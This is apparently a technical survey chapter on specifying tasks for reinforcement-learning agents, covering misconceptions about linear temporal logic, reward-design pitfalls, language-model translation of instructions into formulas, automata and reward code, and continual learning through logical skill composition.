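LTL has only a few operators, but people regularly misunderstand them. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the research for *Little Tricky Logic* after a roboticist made a mistake in a short introduction to LTL at a colloquium and nobody in the audience pointed it out. They used answers from 90 students to find likely misconceptions, then checked for these in other students and in researchers who had used LTL.

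In LTL, a formula such as ¬water U door is true only if the robot eventually reaches the door and stays dry until then. Many people thought it would also be true if the robot stayed dry forever and never reached the door. Half of the students in one survey made this mistake, as did 9 of the 11 who later explained their reasoning aloud. Everyday English may be part of the reason, since "wait here until the bus comes" can be a reasonable instruction even if the bus never comes.

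Others thought that the condition before "until" had to become false when the condition after it became true. On this reading, ¬water U door would require the robot to be in water when it reaches the door. LTL has no such rule, so the robot may stay out of water at the door and afterwards.

The typical mistake with "eventually" (F) was to assume that it refers to the first time something happens. Suppose *key* is true whenever the robot is on the key's square, and the robot may get wet on the way there but must stay dry from its first visit onwards. Someone who makes this mistake might write F(key ∧ G ¬water). But F can refer to any visit, so the robot would still satisfy the formula if it went to the key, rolled through a puddle, returned to the key's square and stayed dry after that.

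Another mistake, the most common one in writing formulas, was to leave out an "always". The table shows both mistakes for the robot, with → meaning "if … then".

| Intended rule | Mistaken formula | Bad run that satisfies it | Correct formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay dry from the first visit to the key onwards | F(key ∧ G ¬water) | key, water, key, then dry forever | ¬key U (key ∧ G ¬water) |
| Be dry one step after every visit to the key | key → X ¬water | bare floor, key, water | G(key → X ¬water) |

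In the second row, the mistaken formula applies only to the first step. If the robot starts anywhere except on the key's square, the "if" part is false and the formula is true whatever the robot does later.

### Writing is harder than reading

Greenman and colleagues asked people to describe formulas in English and to write formulas for English sentences. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) later added five surveys, three of which covered both ordinary LTL and LTLf, its version for finite recordings. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers, including those to questions about whether a particular run satisfies a formula.

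| Group | Judging one run | Describing a formula | Writing a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | – | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | – | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students thinking aloud, 2022 | – | 24% | 47% |
| 31 novices who had only a textbook | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| 24 students on the same course, after a lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |
| 22 students on a specialised course, 2023 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
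| 18 students on a specialised course, 2024 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| 24 people, mostly attending a symposium on LTLf | 8% | 20% | 34% |

The groups answered different questions, so comparisons between rows are unreliable. The symposium group also filled in the survey during a conference and may have rushed the harder questions. But within every row, people made the most mistakes in writing, fewer in describing, and the fewest in judging a single run. This is a problem because a user has to write a formula, or at least approve one, before a learner can be trained from it.

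Some of the mistakes involved the end of a recording. One question asked for a description of G(red → X(¬red ∧ X red)) in LTLf. Seven people got the length wrong, for example by answering that the recording needs at least three steps. No finite recording that contains a red step can satisfy the formula, because each red step requires another one two steps later. In ordinary LTL, the light can keep blinking forever.

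The surveys used very simple systems, such as a panel with three lights, and gave people no software for checking what their formulas meant. Better tools should catch some of these errors, but real specifications are also much longer.

*A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes an online tutor that the researchers have since built around the known mistakes. Each wrong answer it offers matches a particular misconception, so a learner's choice helps show what they have misunderstood. For example, if the right answer is G(e → F h), one wrong answer is e → F h, which lacks the "always" (G). By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and got 23% of them wrong, most often by assuming an "always" that wasn't there. These usage figures don't measure how much the tutor improves understanding.

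### Reward code that looks right line by line

People who write reward functions often work by trial and error. They choose reward values, train an agent, watch what it does and adjust the values. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied this practice in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, using computational experiments and observations of experienced practitioners. The practitioners typically judged how good each action was in each state and set its reward to match. But reinforcement learning maximises the total reward over time, so rewards that rank individual actions correctly can still specify the wrong task.

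This is easy to do with the key-and-door robot. Suppose the designer gives 0 for a step without the key, 0.5 for a step with the key and 1 for reaching the door with it, which ends the episode. The ranking looks sensible, since having the key is better than not having it and finishing is best. With γ = 0.9 and the door 12 steps away, a robot that has just picked up the key can choose between two plans:

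| Plan | Calculation | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the door | 0.5 × (1 − 0.9¹¹) / 0.1 + 0.9¹¹ | 3.7 |
| Keep the key and never finish | 0.5 / 0.1 | 5.0 |

The robot will learn to keep the key and stay away from the door. A person could read this reward code easily and still fail to predict that behavior, because it depends on the sum of the rewards and on when the episode ends.

Trial and error would probably reveal this mistake, since the robot would never finish. But Booth and colleagues also found that designers can fit a reward function too closely to the learning algorithm they test it with, so it may work badly with a different algorithm or different settings. A successful training run is therefore only limited evidence that the code specifies the right task.

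### Dijkstra's argument against natural language

Formulas and reward code are hard to get right, but the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued that ordinary language would not be better in his late-1970s essay *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*. He thought the strictness of formal notation was an advantage, because a few simple rules exclude a great deal of nonsense that people can hardly avoid in their native language. In his view, ordinary language feels natural largely because we can use it to make statements whose nonsense is not obvious. He also argued that mathematics progressed slowly while people wrote it in words and much faster once they had symbols.

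Dijkstra suspected that machines programmed in ordinary language would be as difficult to build as to use. Such machines now exist, so only his argument about using them remains. The usual reply is that a reader can work out much of what the writer meant from the situation, and can ask when that isn't enough. The study of grid puzzles by Acquaviva and colleagues supports the first part of this reply, since a description in words was usually enough.

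The LTL surveys offer some evidence on the same question, because the researchers had to write English sentences for others to translate. One sentence said that a blue light "will turn on". The researchers meant that the light would be on now or at some later time. Some students wrote formulas that required the light to be off first and then come on, which is also a reasonable reading. In the 2021 student survey, 18 formulas were correct for an unintended reading. The researchers reworded their questions, and only one such formula appeared in the next survey.

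This example gives each side some support. People with expert knowledge of ambiguity wrote an ambiguous sentence without noticing, as Dijkstra would have expected, but they could fix it quickly once they saw the answers. The students who chose the unintended reading apparently had no reason to ask, because the sentence was clear to them. The ability to ask questions is therefore less useful when readers can't tell that a sentence has another meaning.

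People can also write nonsense in formal notation. Two people in the later surveys, asked to specify a light that alternates between on and off, wrote G(blue ∧ X ¬blue). This is grammatical LTL, but no run can satisfy it, because it requires the light to be on at every step and off at the next. Software can detect such a contradiction automatically, which is an advantage over English, but it cannot detect when a consistent formula describes the wrong task.

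### Judging behaviour instead of text

People judge single runs more accurately than they write formulas, so some researchers ask them only to judge runs. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes software that keeps a large set of candidate LTLf formulas and shows the user a run. The user accepts or rejects the run, and the software discards every candidate that conflicts with the answer. For the key-and-door robot, the most useful run would be "key, door, water". Accepting it rules out "never in the water", and rejecting it rules out "dry until the door". The user doesn't need to notice beforehand that the sentence is ambiguous.

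Examples can also help people who write their own formulas. *STL Debugger*, a tool described in *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), generates examples from a formula so that the writer can see what it means and revise it. Its developers used it to formalise dangerous traffic situations and found it helpful even though they already knew logic. This is their own experience, not a controlled test. Automatic translation can spare people from writing formulas, but somebody still has to check the result, and examples are useful for that too.

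People can also correct a robot in ordinary language after seeing what it does. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), 12 participants watched a simulated robot and typed corrections until it followed a preference such as keeping coffee away from electronics. Their sentences were imprecise, but the system had learned the intended reward by the end. The researchers told participants which preference to teach, so the study doesn't show whether people would notice a missing preference by themselves. According to the paper, a change in the surroundings can also reveal a new problem after a correction has worked.

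*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) addresses omissions more directly by having the robot tell people which features its reward leaves underspecified, so that they know what to demonstrate. The robot might report, for instance, that its reward leaves unclear how much the robot's distance from a laptop matters. This could help with features the robot already represents, but the robot cannot name a feature it cannot represent.

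Users face the same problem when they judge runs. If *carpet* is not among the atomic propositions, a list of labels will look the same whether the robot crosses carpet or bare floor, so a user who sees only the list can't tell that the robot dirtied the carpet. A video of the run would at least show the wheel marks.

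## Can a task be translated from one form into another without changing its meaning?

Most people can describe a task in a sentence, but training methods that use formulas, automata or reward code need an exact statement of the task. If software could translate the sentence into an exact statement, a person could write the sentence and the agent could train on the translation.

Translation between formal notations can be exact. Software can convert any LTLf formula into an automaton that accepts the same recordings, because both have fixed rules for what they accept. Some automata have no equivalent LTLf formula, such as one that checks for an even number of switch presses. A natural-language sentence has no such fixed rules, so the translator has to choose an interpretation.

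### From a sentence to a formula

Translating a robot instruction such as "Fetch the key, then go to the door, and never step in the water" into a logical formula takes three steps, and the meaning can change at each one. The translator has to find the propositions, choose the operators that join them, and ground each symbol in the robot's surroundings.

| Step | Result | How the meaning could change |
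|---|---|---|
| Find the propositions | *key*, *door*, *water* | *key* means "on the key's square", so the robot need not pick the key up |
| Choose the operators | F(key ∧ F door) ∧ G ¬water | F key ∧ F door ∧ G ¬water would lose the order |
| Ground the symbols | *door* is the door at (6, 4) | The person meant a different door |

The steps can fail separately, so a formula with the right operators may still send the robot to the wrong door.

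Lang2LTL and NL2TL, two systems from 2023, first replace the phrases for objects and places with placeholders, a step called lifting. A command might become "Fetch a, then go to b, and never step in c", which a language model only has to translate into F(a ∧ F b) ∧ G ¬c. The same formula can be used in a kitchen or a warehouse. Lang2LTL also grounds the phrases, meaning it matches them to actual objects and places, and *GinSign* (2025) measured how often Lang2LTL gets each part right.

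| Domain | Operators correct | Operators and grounding correct |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights | 100% | 73.6% |
| Search and rescue | 100% | 59.0% |
| Warehouse | 100% | 38.8% |

GinSign's own method, which focuses on grounding, scored 93% to 98% on the stricter measure. The perfect scores for operators may also depend on the kind of sentence being translated. On requirements with more deeply nested conditions, *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) found that Lang2LTL got 2.1% right, because it kept producing formulas for simple sequences of goals.

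Another early system, nl2spec, lets the user correct its translation. Along with the formula, it gives a dictionary that links fragments of the sentence to fragments of the formula. If it has linked "never step in the water" to F ¬water, the user can change that entry to G ¬water without rewriting the rest. The puddle ambiguity is harder to fix this way, because the "dry until the door" reading changes the structure of the whole formula.

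### What counts as a correct translation?

The simplest way to score a translation is to check whether it matches a reference formula symbol for symbol. This is too strict, because it rejects ¬F water when the reference is G ¬water, even though the two mean the same thing. A check for logical equivalence avoids this problem by having software search for a run that satisfies one formula but not the other.

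Equivalence checks treat propositions with different names as unrelated, so they report a difference if the model writes *puddle* and the reference has *water*. Replacing all the names with placeholders removes this problem, but then a formula about the wrong door also passes, as Lang2LTL's scores show. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026), which deals with logics about what groups of agents can achieve, uses a language model to judge the meaning of every output that isn't an exact match. This judge can recognise that *puddle* means *water*, but it can also make logical mistakes that an equivalence check would not.

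Checking syntax is a much weaker test than any of these. *LTLGuard* (2026) raised the share of valid formulas from the small model Mistral-7B from 10% to 92.8%, mainly by restricting its output to LTL's grammar and showing it relevant examples. But only 38.5% of the formulas were equivalent to the expected ones.

Every measure that uses a reference formula also depends on how its author read the sentence. If the reference formula means "never in the water" and the model's formula means "dry until the door", the model loses a point, even though the sentence allows both readings.

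### How accurate are recent models?

In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave six language models 15 requirements from real software documents. Each model translated each requirement five times, and the researchers judged all 450 formulas by hand, using their own formulas only as guides. GPT 5.2 did best, with 83% of its formulas correct, followed by Gemini 3 Pro Preview with 81% and Claude Opus 4.5 with 75%. GPT 5-mini scored lowest, with 63%.

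GPT 5.2 was also the least consistent. Only 37% of the pairs of formulas it wrote for the same requirement had the same structure. Several of the differing formulas were equivalent, so an exact-match test would have understated its accuracy.

About a quarter of the formulas were wrong, and some had more than one error. The table lists the five most common types of error and the rarest, invalid syntax.

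| Error | Count |
|---|---|
| Leaves out part of the requirement | 32 |
| Defines a proposition badly | 29 |
| Can be true when the requirement is violated | 23 |
| Lacks a temporal operator | 18 |
| Defines propositions that the formula doesn't use | 12 |
| Uses invalid syntax | 2 |

The hardest requirement allowed an operator to override a system manually except under two conditions, and only 17% of the translations were correct. A robot example shows the mistake the models made. Given "the robot may enter the ward except during cleaning", a model might write G(¬cleaning → may_enter). This formula guarantees permission when nobody is cleaning but doesn't forbid entry during cleaning, so the rule also needs G(cleaning → ¬may_enter).

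Another difficult requirement was that only the person who started a call could talk and everyone else could only listen. The models often formalised only one of these two conditions. Long requirements were not necessarily hard. One with many propositions had a success rate of 87% because its phrases corresponded closely to LTL operators.

Fifteen requirements are too few to rank the models reliably, and newer models may do better. The models also invented their own propositions, so the study did not test whether a machine could detect them. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, where the models had to use propositions from a given list, an older model, GPT-4o, produced an equivalent formula only 14.7% of the time, even with five examples. Most of its failures came from using names not on the list. The two studies' percentages come from different models and requirements, but the stricter test is closer to what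 training requires, because a robot needs propositions it can detect.

### From a sentence to an automaton

A reward machine needs states, transitions, rewards and a labelling function. In *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes all four from a description of the task and a picture of the environment. The labelling functions are short pieces of Python, so a programmer could read the code for the key-and-door robot and see whether it checks that the robot is carrying the key or only that the robot is on the key's square.

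A second model criticises the draft, the first revises it, and a person can approve or correct the result. The model also writes an instruction for each state of the machine, such as "pick up a blue key". During training, the policy receives this instruction as a vector, so what it learns about red keys can help it with blue ones.

With these machines, an agent solved three long grid-world tasks that involved keys, locked doors and obstacles, while the comparison agents made no progress. In a Minecraft-like world, another agent learned to gather wood, stone and iron and then mine a diamond. But the agents also received the environment's own reward for finishing, so the machines served largely as "bread crumbs". The results show that the machines helped the agents learn, but they don't show that the machines meant the same as the descriptions, because a machine that left out a prohibition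 could have helped just as much.

Creus Castanyer and colleagues assessed the translations more directly, using open models on 1,000 tasks. Larger models wrote fully correct machines more often, and one model was better at the machine's structure than at the labelling code. Another language model judged the results, so its errors could affect these scores.

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues (2024), in *L\*LM*, had found that asking a language model for a whole automaton gave seemingly random results. Their method instead asks the model about single sequences of events:

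1. Software finds the two smallest automata that agree with all the examples so far.
2. It picks a sequence that one automaton accepts and the other rejects.
3. The language model answers "yes", "no" or "unsure" to the question of whether the sequence fits the description.
4. A "yes" or "no" becomes a new example. After an "unsure", the software asks about another sequence.

For the key-and-door task, one useful sequence is "key, door, water". The sentence leaves unclear whether this sequence is acceptable, so "unsure" is the right answer. Without that option, the model would have to guess, and the guess would become part of the task.

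Demonstrations can supply what the description leaves out. In the experiment, a robot had to avoid lava, reach a charger, and dry off before charging if it got wet. Some of the descriptions omitted the drying rule. In one demonstration, however, the robot slips into water and then makes a detour to a drying tile. The software gives each candidate automaton a score, and the lowest score wins:

U = −log P + λ × size

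Here P is the probability that a robot pursuing the candidate task would have behaved as in the demonstration, and λ sets the penalty for a larger automaton. Suppose P is 0.001 without the drying rule, because the detour would be pointless, and 0.5 with it. With natural logarithms, λ = 1, and automata of three and five states, the scores are 6.9 + 3 = 9.9 without the rule and 0.7 + 5 = 5.7 with it. The software chooses the lower score, so it adds the rule even though nobody stated it.

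When the software used only the demonstrations, it failed to find an automaton that scored as well as the true one. When it could also question the language model, many runs found the correct automaton, and others found one nearly indistinguishable from it in that grid. Letting the model answer "unsure" improved the results. Even when the description contained every rule, the system needed 5 to 15 rounds of analysing the demonstrations. These results come from one small grid and an early open model, Mixtral. A current model would probably need less help.

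### From a sentence to reward code

Reward code adds a further choice to the translation, which is how much each event should be worth. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) automated the trial and error that people use to find these numbers:

1. GPT-4 reads the task description and the simulator's source code, with any existing reward code removed, and writes 16 reward functions.
2. A separate agent trains on each function that runs.
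3. A fitness function, a hand-written program that measures success, scores each trained agent. Software also records how every component of the reward changed during training.
4. GPT-4 receives the best reward function with these statistics and writes 16 revised versions.

One search runs for five rounds, which can mean 80 training runs. The statistics matter because a low score alone doesn't show what went wrong. The earlier faulty reward, for example, gave the robot 0.5 for every step it had the key, so the robot never finished the task. The statistics would show the key component rising to its maximum and the door component staying at zero. GPT-4 could then change the code to reward the key only once.

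On 29 simulated tasks, Eureka's rewards beat those written by experts 83% of the time. But the task was specified by a fitness function as well as a sentence, and the fitness function determined which reward was best. Eureka was largely searching for a reward that made an existing checking program easier to satisfy. If the fitness function checks only that the robot reaches the door with the key, a robot that wades through water to get there receives the maximum score, and neither the score nor the statistics would lead GPT-4 to add a penalty for water.

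Eureka's successors try to judge the behaviour against the sentence itself. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, use a vision-language model, GPT-5, to split the instruction into subtasks, watch videos of the trained agents and explain where each subtask failed. In one task, a simulated humanoid had to stand behind a package, keep contact with it and push it to a goal. Under Eureka's reward, it threw the package. The new method's robot at first leaned on the package with its torso. After seeing the video, GPT-5 multiplied the reward for forward movement by this quantity:

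```python
bilateral_contact = min(left_contact, right_contact)
```

The reward now depends on the weaker of the two hands' contacts, just as "and" takes the smaller value in signal temporal logic. Over several revisions, the robot's rating for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68, although it had been delivering the package almost from the start. Across four humanoid tasks, the average rating was 0.70, compared with 0.47 for Eureka, with a slightly lower success rate. GPT-4.1 rated the robot's behavior from videos, so it could have missed some of the same errors as the model that revised the rewards.

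*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared six published methods with equal amounts of training. REvolve, which evolves several groups of reward functions separately, did best on three of the four sets of tasks, and Lee and colleagues' method did best on the humanoid set. There was little consistent difference among the others. Of 30 design choices, only four clearly helped, including summarising the feedback and keeping the policy from its best point in training. Later rounds brought smaller gains, probably because the models mostly adjusted the weights of existing terms. Researchers still use Eureka's loop as a baseline, and *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) runs a small version of it with GPT-6 Astra.

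Two of the researchers who made the comparison also watched videos and rated how fully the agents had completed their tasks. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark scores for a robot arm at a table, but 0.36 for robots that assist patients and 0.26 for humanoids. In one task, a policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well even though the robot at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Force is hard to see in a video, so a vision-language model that judges only the images would probably miss this too.

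### How can someone check a translation?

Reading the translation is an unreliable check, because people often approve formulas that permit the wrong behaviour. Another option is to ask the user about examples. *Planning and Specification Problems for Multi-Robot Systems, Powered by Formal Methods* (Gavran, 2022) describes LTLTalk, which prompts the user for one demonstration when it can't interpret a command. It finds formulas that fit both the command and the demonstration, then simulates the robot in different situations. The user approves or declines each simulation until one formula remains. LTLTalk also adds the user's wording to its grammar, so it gradually learns the phrases that a group of users prefers.

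Software can also translate the result back into English and compare it with the original. *LOGICPO* (2025) does this for first-order logic, a logic of objects and their properties, by measuring how similar the vectors for the two texts are. Similar vectors are weak evidence that the meanings match, because opposite instructions can use the same words. An accurate back-translation can also hide an ambiguity. For example, F(key ∧ F door) ∧ G ¬water becomes "Fetch the key, then go to the door, and never step in the water", which is the original sentence word for word, so someone who meant to forbid water only until the door is reached would not notice that the formula forbids it permanently.

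The run "key, door, water" satisfies only one of the two formulas, so showing it as a counterexample would reveal the difference. Yalcinkaya and colleagues similarly used counterexamples to correct English descriptions of automata. A designer can get several candidate formulas by having a model translate the sentence many times, but if every translation contains the same mistake, there will be no counterexample to show.

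An equivalence check has the same weakness. If two texts differ, at least one must be wrong, but both may be wrong even when they agree. For example, if the author forgot to mention the new carpet, every version of the task can agree and the robot will still drive over it.

Information about what the author wants has to come from outside these texts, as the drying rule did in the demonstration. One way to get it is for the author to watch the trained robot, though this can take many runs. If the author would object to one run in 20, then 20 random runs have a 64% chance of including such a run, and 59 runs have a 95% chance. Asking the author only about runs on which the candidate formulas disagree takes fewer questions, but if no candidate mentions the carpet, none of those questions will be about it.

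## How does the form of specification affect learning many tasks in sequence?

Continual learning means learning a series of tasks one after another without losing the earlier ones. This is hard for a neural network because all the tasks share the same weights. Suppose the robot learns the key-and-door task, then coffee deliveries, then mail deliveries. Training on mail deliveries changes weights that the policy also uses to fetch the key, so the robot may become much worse at the key-and-door task. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

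Learning one task can also help with another. Forward transfer is the benefit that earlier tasks bring to a later one. For example, a robot that already knows the way to the office learns coffee deliveries faster. Backward transfer is the effect, good or bad, of later tasks on an earlier one.

A task specification can identify the learner's current task and show how it relates to earlier ones. An arbitrary label such as "task 7" only identifies the task, so a robot couldn't tell from the label that it already has half of the necessary skills. The formulas F(key ∧ F door) and F(card ∧ F door) show that both tasks end with going to the door, and so do the sentences "fetch the key, then go to the door" and "fetch the card, then go to the door". Software can find the shared part of the formulas by following rules, but a network has to learn to recognise it in the sentences.

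### Measuring forgetting and transfer

Zheng, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Lifelong Learning of Large Language Models*, give the usual formulas. Let aₜ,ᵢ be the score on task i after the learner has learned t tasks, and let ãᵢ be the score of a new model trained on task i alone. Then:

- Backward transfer = the average of aₜ,ᵢ − aᵢ,ᵢ over the earlier tasks
- Forgetting = the average of (best score so far on task i) − aₜ,ᵢ over the earlier tasks
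- Forward transfer = the average of aᵢ,ᵢ − ãᵢ over every task after the first

Suppose the robot's success rates are as follows:

| After learning | Key and door | Coffee | Mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door | 90% | | |
| Coffee | 70% | 80% | |
| Mail | 60% | 85% | 90% |

The key-and-door score has fallen by 30 points since January and the coffee score has risen by 5, so backward transfer is (−30 + 5) / 2 = −12.5 points. Forgetting is (30 + 0) / 2 = 15 points, because this measure counts the improvement at coffee as zero. If new models reach 75% on coffee and 80% on mail, forward transfer is (5 + 10) / 2 = 7.5 points. An average over all three tasks would hide most of this, because it is a respectable 78% even though the robot now fails at its first task 40% of the time.

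### Sharing values between formulas

*Teaching Multiple Tasks to an RL Agent using LTL* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) uses progression to find what several tasks have in common. Its algorithm, LPOPL, collects every formula that the original ones can progress to, as in building an automaton. F(key ∧ F door) and F(card ∧ F door) both progress to F door, so LPOPL learns three separate value functions, one for each formula.

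After every move, LPOPL updates all the value functions, whichever task the robot is doing. Suppose the robot has already learned the way to the door from the card task, and now steps onto the key's square for the first time. The door is five moves away and γ is 0.9, so the best value of F door at that square is 0.9⁴, or about 0.656. The updates are:

| Formula | Remaining formula after the move | Target for the new estimate |
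|---|---|---|
| F(key ∧ F door) | F door | 0.9 × 0.656 = 0.59 |
| F(card ∧ F door) | No change | 0.9 × its own best value at this square |
| F door | No change | 0.9 × 0.656 = 0.59 |

A single visit to the key gives a useful estimate for the key task, even though the robot has never completed it. Counterfactual experiences give such estimates for the states of one reward machine, while LPOPL also shares what it learns between tasks.

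Toro Icarte and colleagues tested LPOPL on ten tasks in small Minecraft-like grids. LPOPL learned 27 value functions, while the strongest hierarchical method learned 8 skills, but LPOPL improved about as fast at first and ended with better policies. The difference was clearest on five maps that the researchers picked from 1,000 because taking the shortest route to complete each step gave a particularly poor overall route. Removing unnecessary ordering from the formulas, such as a rule that wood must come before grass, raised the best possible reward by 8%.

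If the value functions are stored in tables, LPOPL provably converges to an optimal policy for every task, and learning one formula can't overwrite another's table. However, the number of extracted formulas can grow exponentially with the length of the original formulas, and each extracted formula adds an update to every step. The robot had all ten formulas from the beginning. Toro Icarte and colleagues call the case where new tasks arrive later a trivial extension, but they did not test it.

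### Storing values for future formulas

*Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Formulas and Reward Machines* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2021) presents LSRM, a method for tasks that arrive over time. LSRM stores a growing reward machine, the formulas it has learned and a value function for each state of the machine.

Progression finds only the endings of tasks. It extracts "office" from "coffee, then office", but never "coffee", which would be useful for a later task such as "coffee, then library". Zheng and colleagues therefore add an operator, "then", to LTL, so that software can also extract the first part. When LSRM receives "coffee, then office", it stores the whole formula as well as "coffee" and "office". If the next task is "mail, then office", it adds only the new formula and "mail".

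The system then builds starting values for the new task from the stored ones. Suppose the robot is at a square where its stored values are 0.8 for going north and 0.5 for going east when the task is coffee, and 0.2 and 0.6 when the task is mail. The rule depends on how the new task combines the old ones:

| New task | Rule that worked best | North | East |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee and mail, in either order | Average the values | 0.50 | 0.55 |
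| Coffee or mail | Use the task with the higher best value | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Coffee, then mail | Use the values for the first task | 0.80 | 0.50 |

These are only starting estimates, which ordinary learning then corrects. A poor combination can therefore slow the robot down without ruining the final policy.

Zheng and colleagues gave the robot two new tasks per phase, with six tasks in total in a simulated office and ten in a Minecraft-like grid. From the second phase onwards, LSRM learned faster than methods that started from scratch. Even with the worst combination rules, it did better than the basic method. They measured how quickly the robot learned each new pair of tasks but did not report how well it still did the old ones, so their results are evidence of forward transfer only.

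LSRM also rewrites a new formula into the version with the fewest unfamiliar parts, using rules that resemble ordinary algebra. One rule treats "(A then C) and (B then C)" as equivalent to "(A and B) then C". The paper states this rule for all formulas. It is correct if C is "eventually reach the door", but fails if C is "stay dry until the door". In the run "key, water, card, door", the robot satisfies "fetch the key and the card, then stay dry until the door" because it stays dry after it has both items. It violates the longer version because it gets wet between the key and the door. If a designer uses these rules with prohibitions without checking that the two versions are equivalent, the robot may train on a slightly different task.

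### Combining skills with "and", "or" and "not"

In some cases, a robot can combine skills without any further training. Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020), in *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning*, consider tasks in which an agent has to reach one of several goals. An ordinary value function isn't enough for this, because it reflects only the best goal for its own task, usually the nearest one. They therefore learn an extended value function Q(s, g, a), which gives the value of action a in state s if the agent is trying to reach goal g. If the agent ends up at a different goal, it gets a very large penalty. The skills combine as follows:

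- A or B: max(Q_A, Q_B)
- A and B: min(Q_A, Q_B)
- not A: (Q_max + Q_min) − Q_A

Q_max is the value function for a task in which every goal is good, and Q_min is the one for a task in which every goal is bad.

Suppose a room contains four objects, and the robot has learned "get something red" and "get a ball". Each move subtracts 0.1 from the reward, a correct object adds 2 and a wrong one adds 0. The table shows the value of going to each object by the shortest route.

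| Object | Moves away | Red | Ball | Red and ball | Red and not ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red ball | 6 | 1.4 | 1.4 | **1.4** | −0.6 |
| Red box | 2 | **1.8** | −0.2 | −0.2 | **1.8** |
| Blue ball | 3 | −0.3 | **1.7** | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Blue box | 5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The robot goes to the object with the highest value. Given "red and ball", it goes to the red ball, though neither original skill would have taken it there.

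The number of possible combinations grows extremely fast. Two base tasks divide the objects into up to four types, and a new task can count each type as correct or wrong, so there are 2⁴ = 16 tasks. In general, n suitable base tasks give up to 2^(2ⁿ) combinations, which is 256 for three base tasks and more than 4 billion for five. (This total includes the tasks in which every object is correct or none is.)

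Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that each combined skill is optimal under these conditions:

- The tasks have the same states, actions and transition rules.
- Actions have no random effects.
- The tasks differ only in the rewards for reaching the goals.
- The agent has learned the optimal extended value functions for the base tasks.

The complete Boolean algebra also requires each goal's reward to be one of two values. In extra experiments that violated some of these conditions, including some with random movement, the combined policies were still optimal or very close to it.

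*A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof, 2026) shows that most of the base tasks are unnecessary. Each row of the table above contains only two different numbers, one for when the object is correct and one for when it is wrong. An agent that has learned Q_max and Q_min therefore has every number it needs, and can handle a new task by looking up the right one for each goal. With 40 goals, the original method would learn 8 value functions, and the new one learns 2. Learning the extra value functions did not improve performance in any of the paper's experiments. So the agent can handle a huge number of combinations mostly because it has learned how to reach every goal, and the logical expression only has to specify which goals count.

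This shortcut can fail when actions have random effects. Suppose a chute takes the robot quickly to either the red box or the blue box, with equal probability. If the task is to get any box, the chute is an excellent choice. But its score is very low under the value function for the red box, because it may lead to the blue one, and very low under the value function for the blue box, because it may lead to the red one. Taking the larger of these two scores therefore undervalues the chute. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove with a counterexample that in random environments, every set of acceptable goals may need its own optimal policy, and the number of such sets doubles with each new goal.

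The same research group adapted the algebra to series of tasks that the agent doesn't know in advance. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning with Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (2023), this version provides guarantees about how well the agent's skills generalise to an unknown distribution of tasks. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof add that in random environments, the guarantee is only that the combined policies are within some bound of the best.

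### Skills for tasks with several steps

The Boolean algebra specifies where the robot should finish, but not the order of steps or what happens on the way. *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that the algebra is for reaching goals by the shortest path. The skill "door and not water" would take the robot to a dry door, but the route might cross water.

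*Skill Machines* (Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues, 2022) addresses both problems. The robot first learns a basic skill for each proposition. It also records any constraint it has broken since the skill began, so "reach the key without touching water" becomes a different goal from "reach the key". For a new LTL task, software builds a reward machine, plans which transition to take from each state and assigns that state a Boolean combination of skills. In the key-and-door task, the robot uses the combination for "reach the key without touching water" in the state "no key" and the one for "reach the door without touching water" in the state "has key".

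The resulting policy provably completes the task if the robot can achieve the condition for every transition from any situation and actions have no random effects. The first assumption fails in the locked-room example, where entering the wrong room makes the next subgoal unreachable. Even when both assumptions hold, the policy may take an inefficient route because the planner chooses the best skill for each step separately. An optimal choice of skills always exists, but this method may not find it.

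In the office simulation, the robot spent 100,000 steps learning 11 basic skills and then used them for all the tasks. In the hardest task, it had to deliver mail until there was none left, then deliver coffee as long as people were in the office, then patrol four rooms, all without breaking any decorations. Ordinary Q-learning failed completely at this task after 400,000 steps. The combined skills were close to optimal from the start and improved when the robot used them as a starting point for further learning. In a video game with image inputs, the basic skills were imperfect, and their errors sometimes added up to failure on harder tasks.

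A description of what each skill achieves can also show which old skills are relevant to a new task. In *Symbolic Planning and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Illanes, Yan and colleagues give a planner the preconditions and effects of each high-level action. For the goal "have a hammer and a pickaxe", the planner works out which actions are needed and which of them can come in any order. The robot chooses only among trained skills that advance this plan, and it found good policies for new goals after very little training. When it could choose from all its skills, it needed up to ten times as many steps to match a robot that followed one fixed plan.

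### Programs as a library of skills

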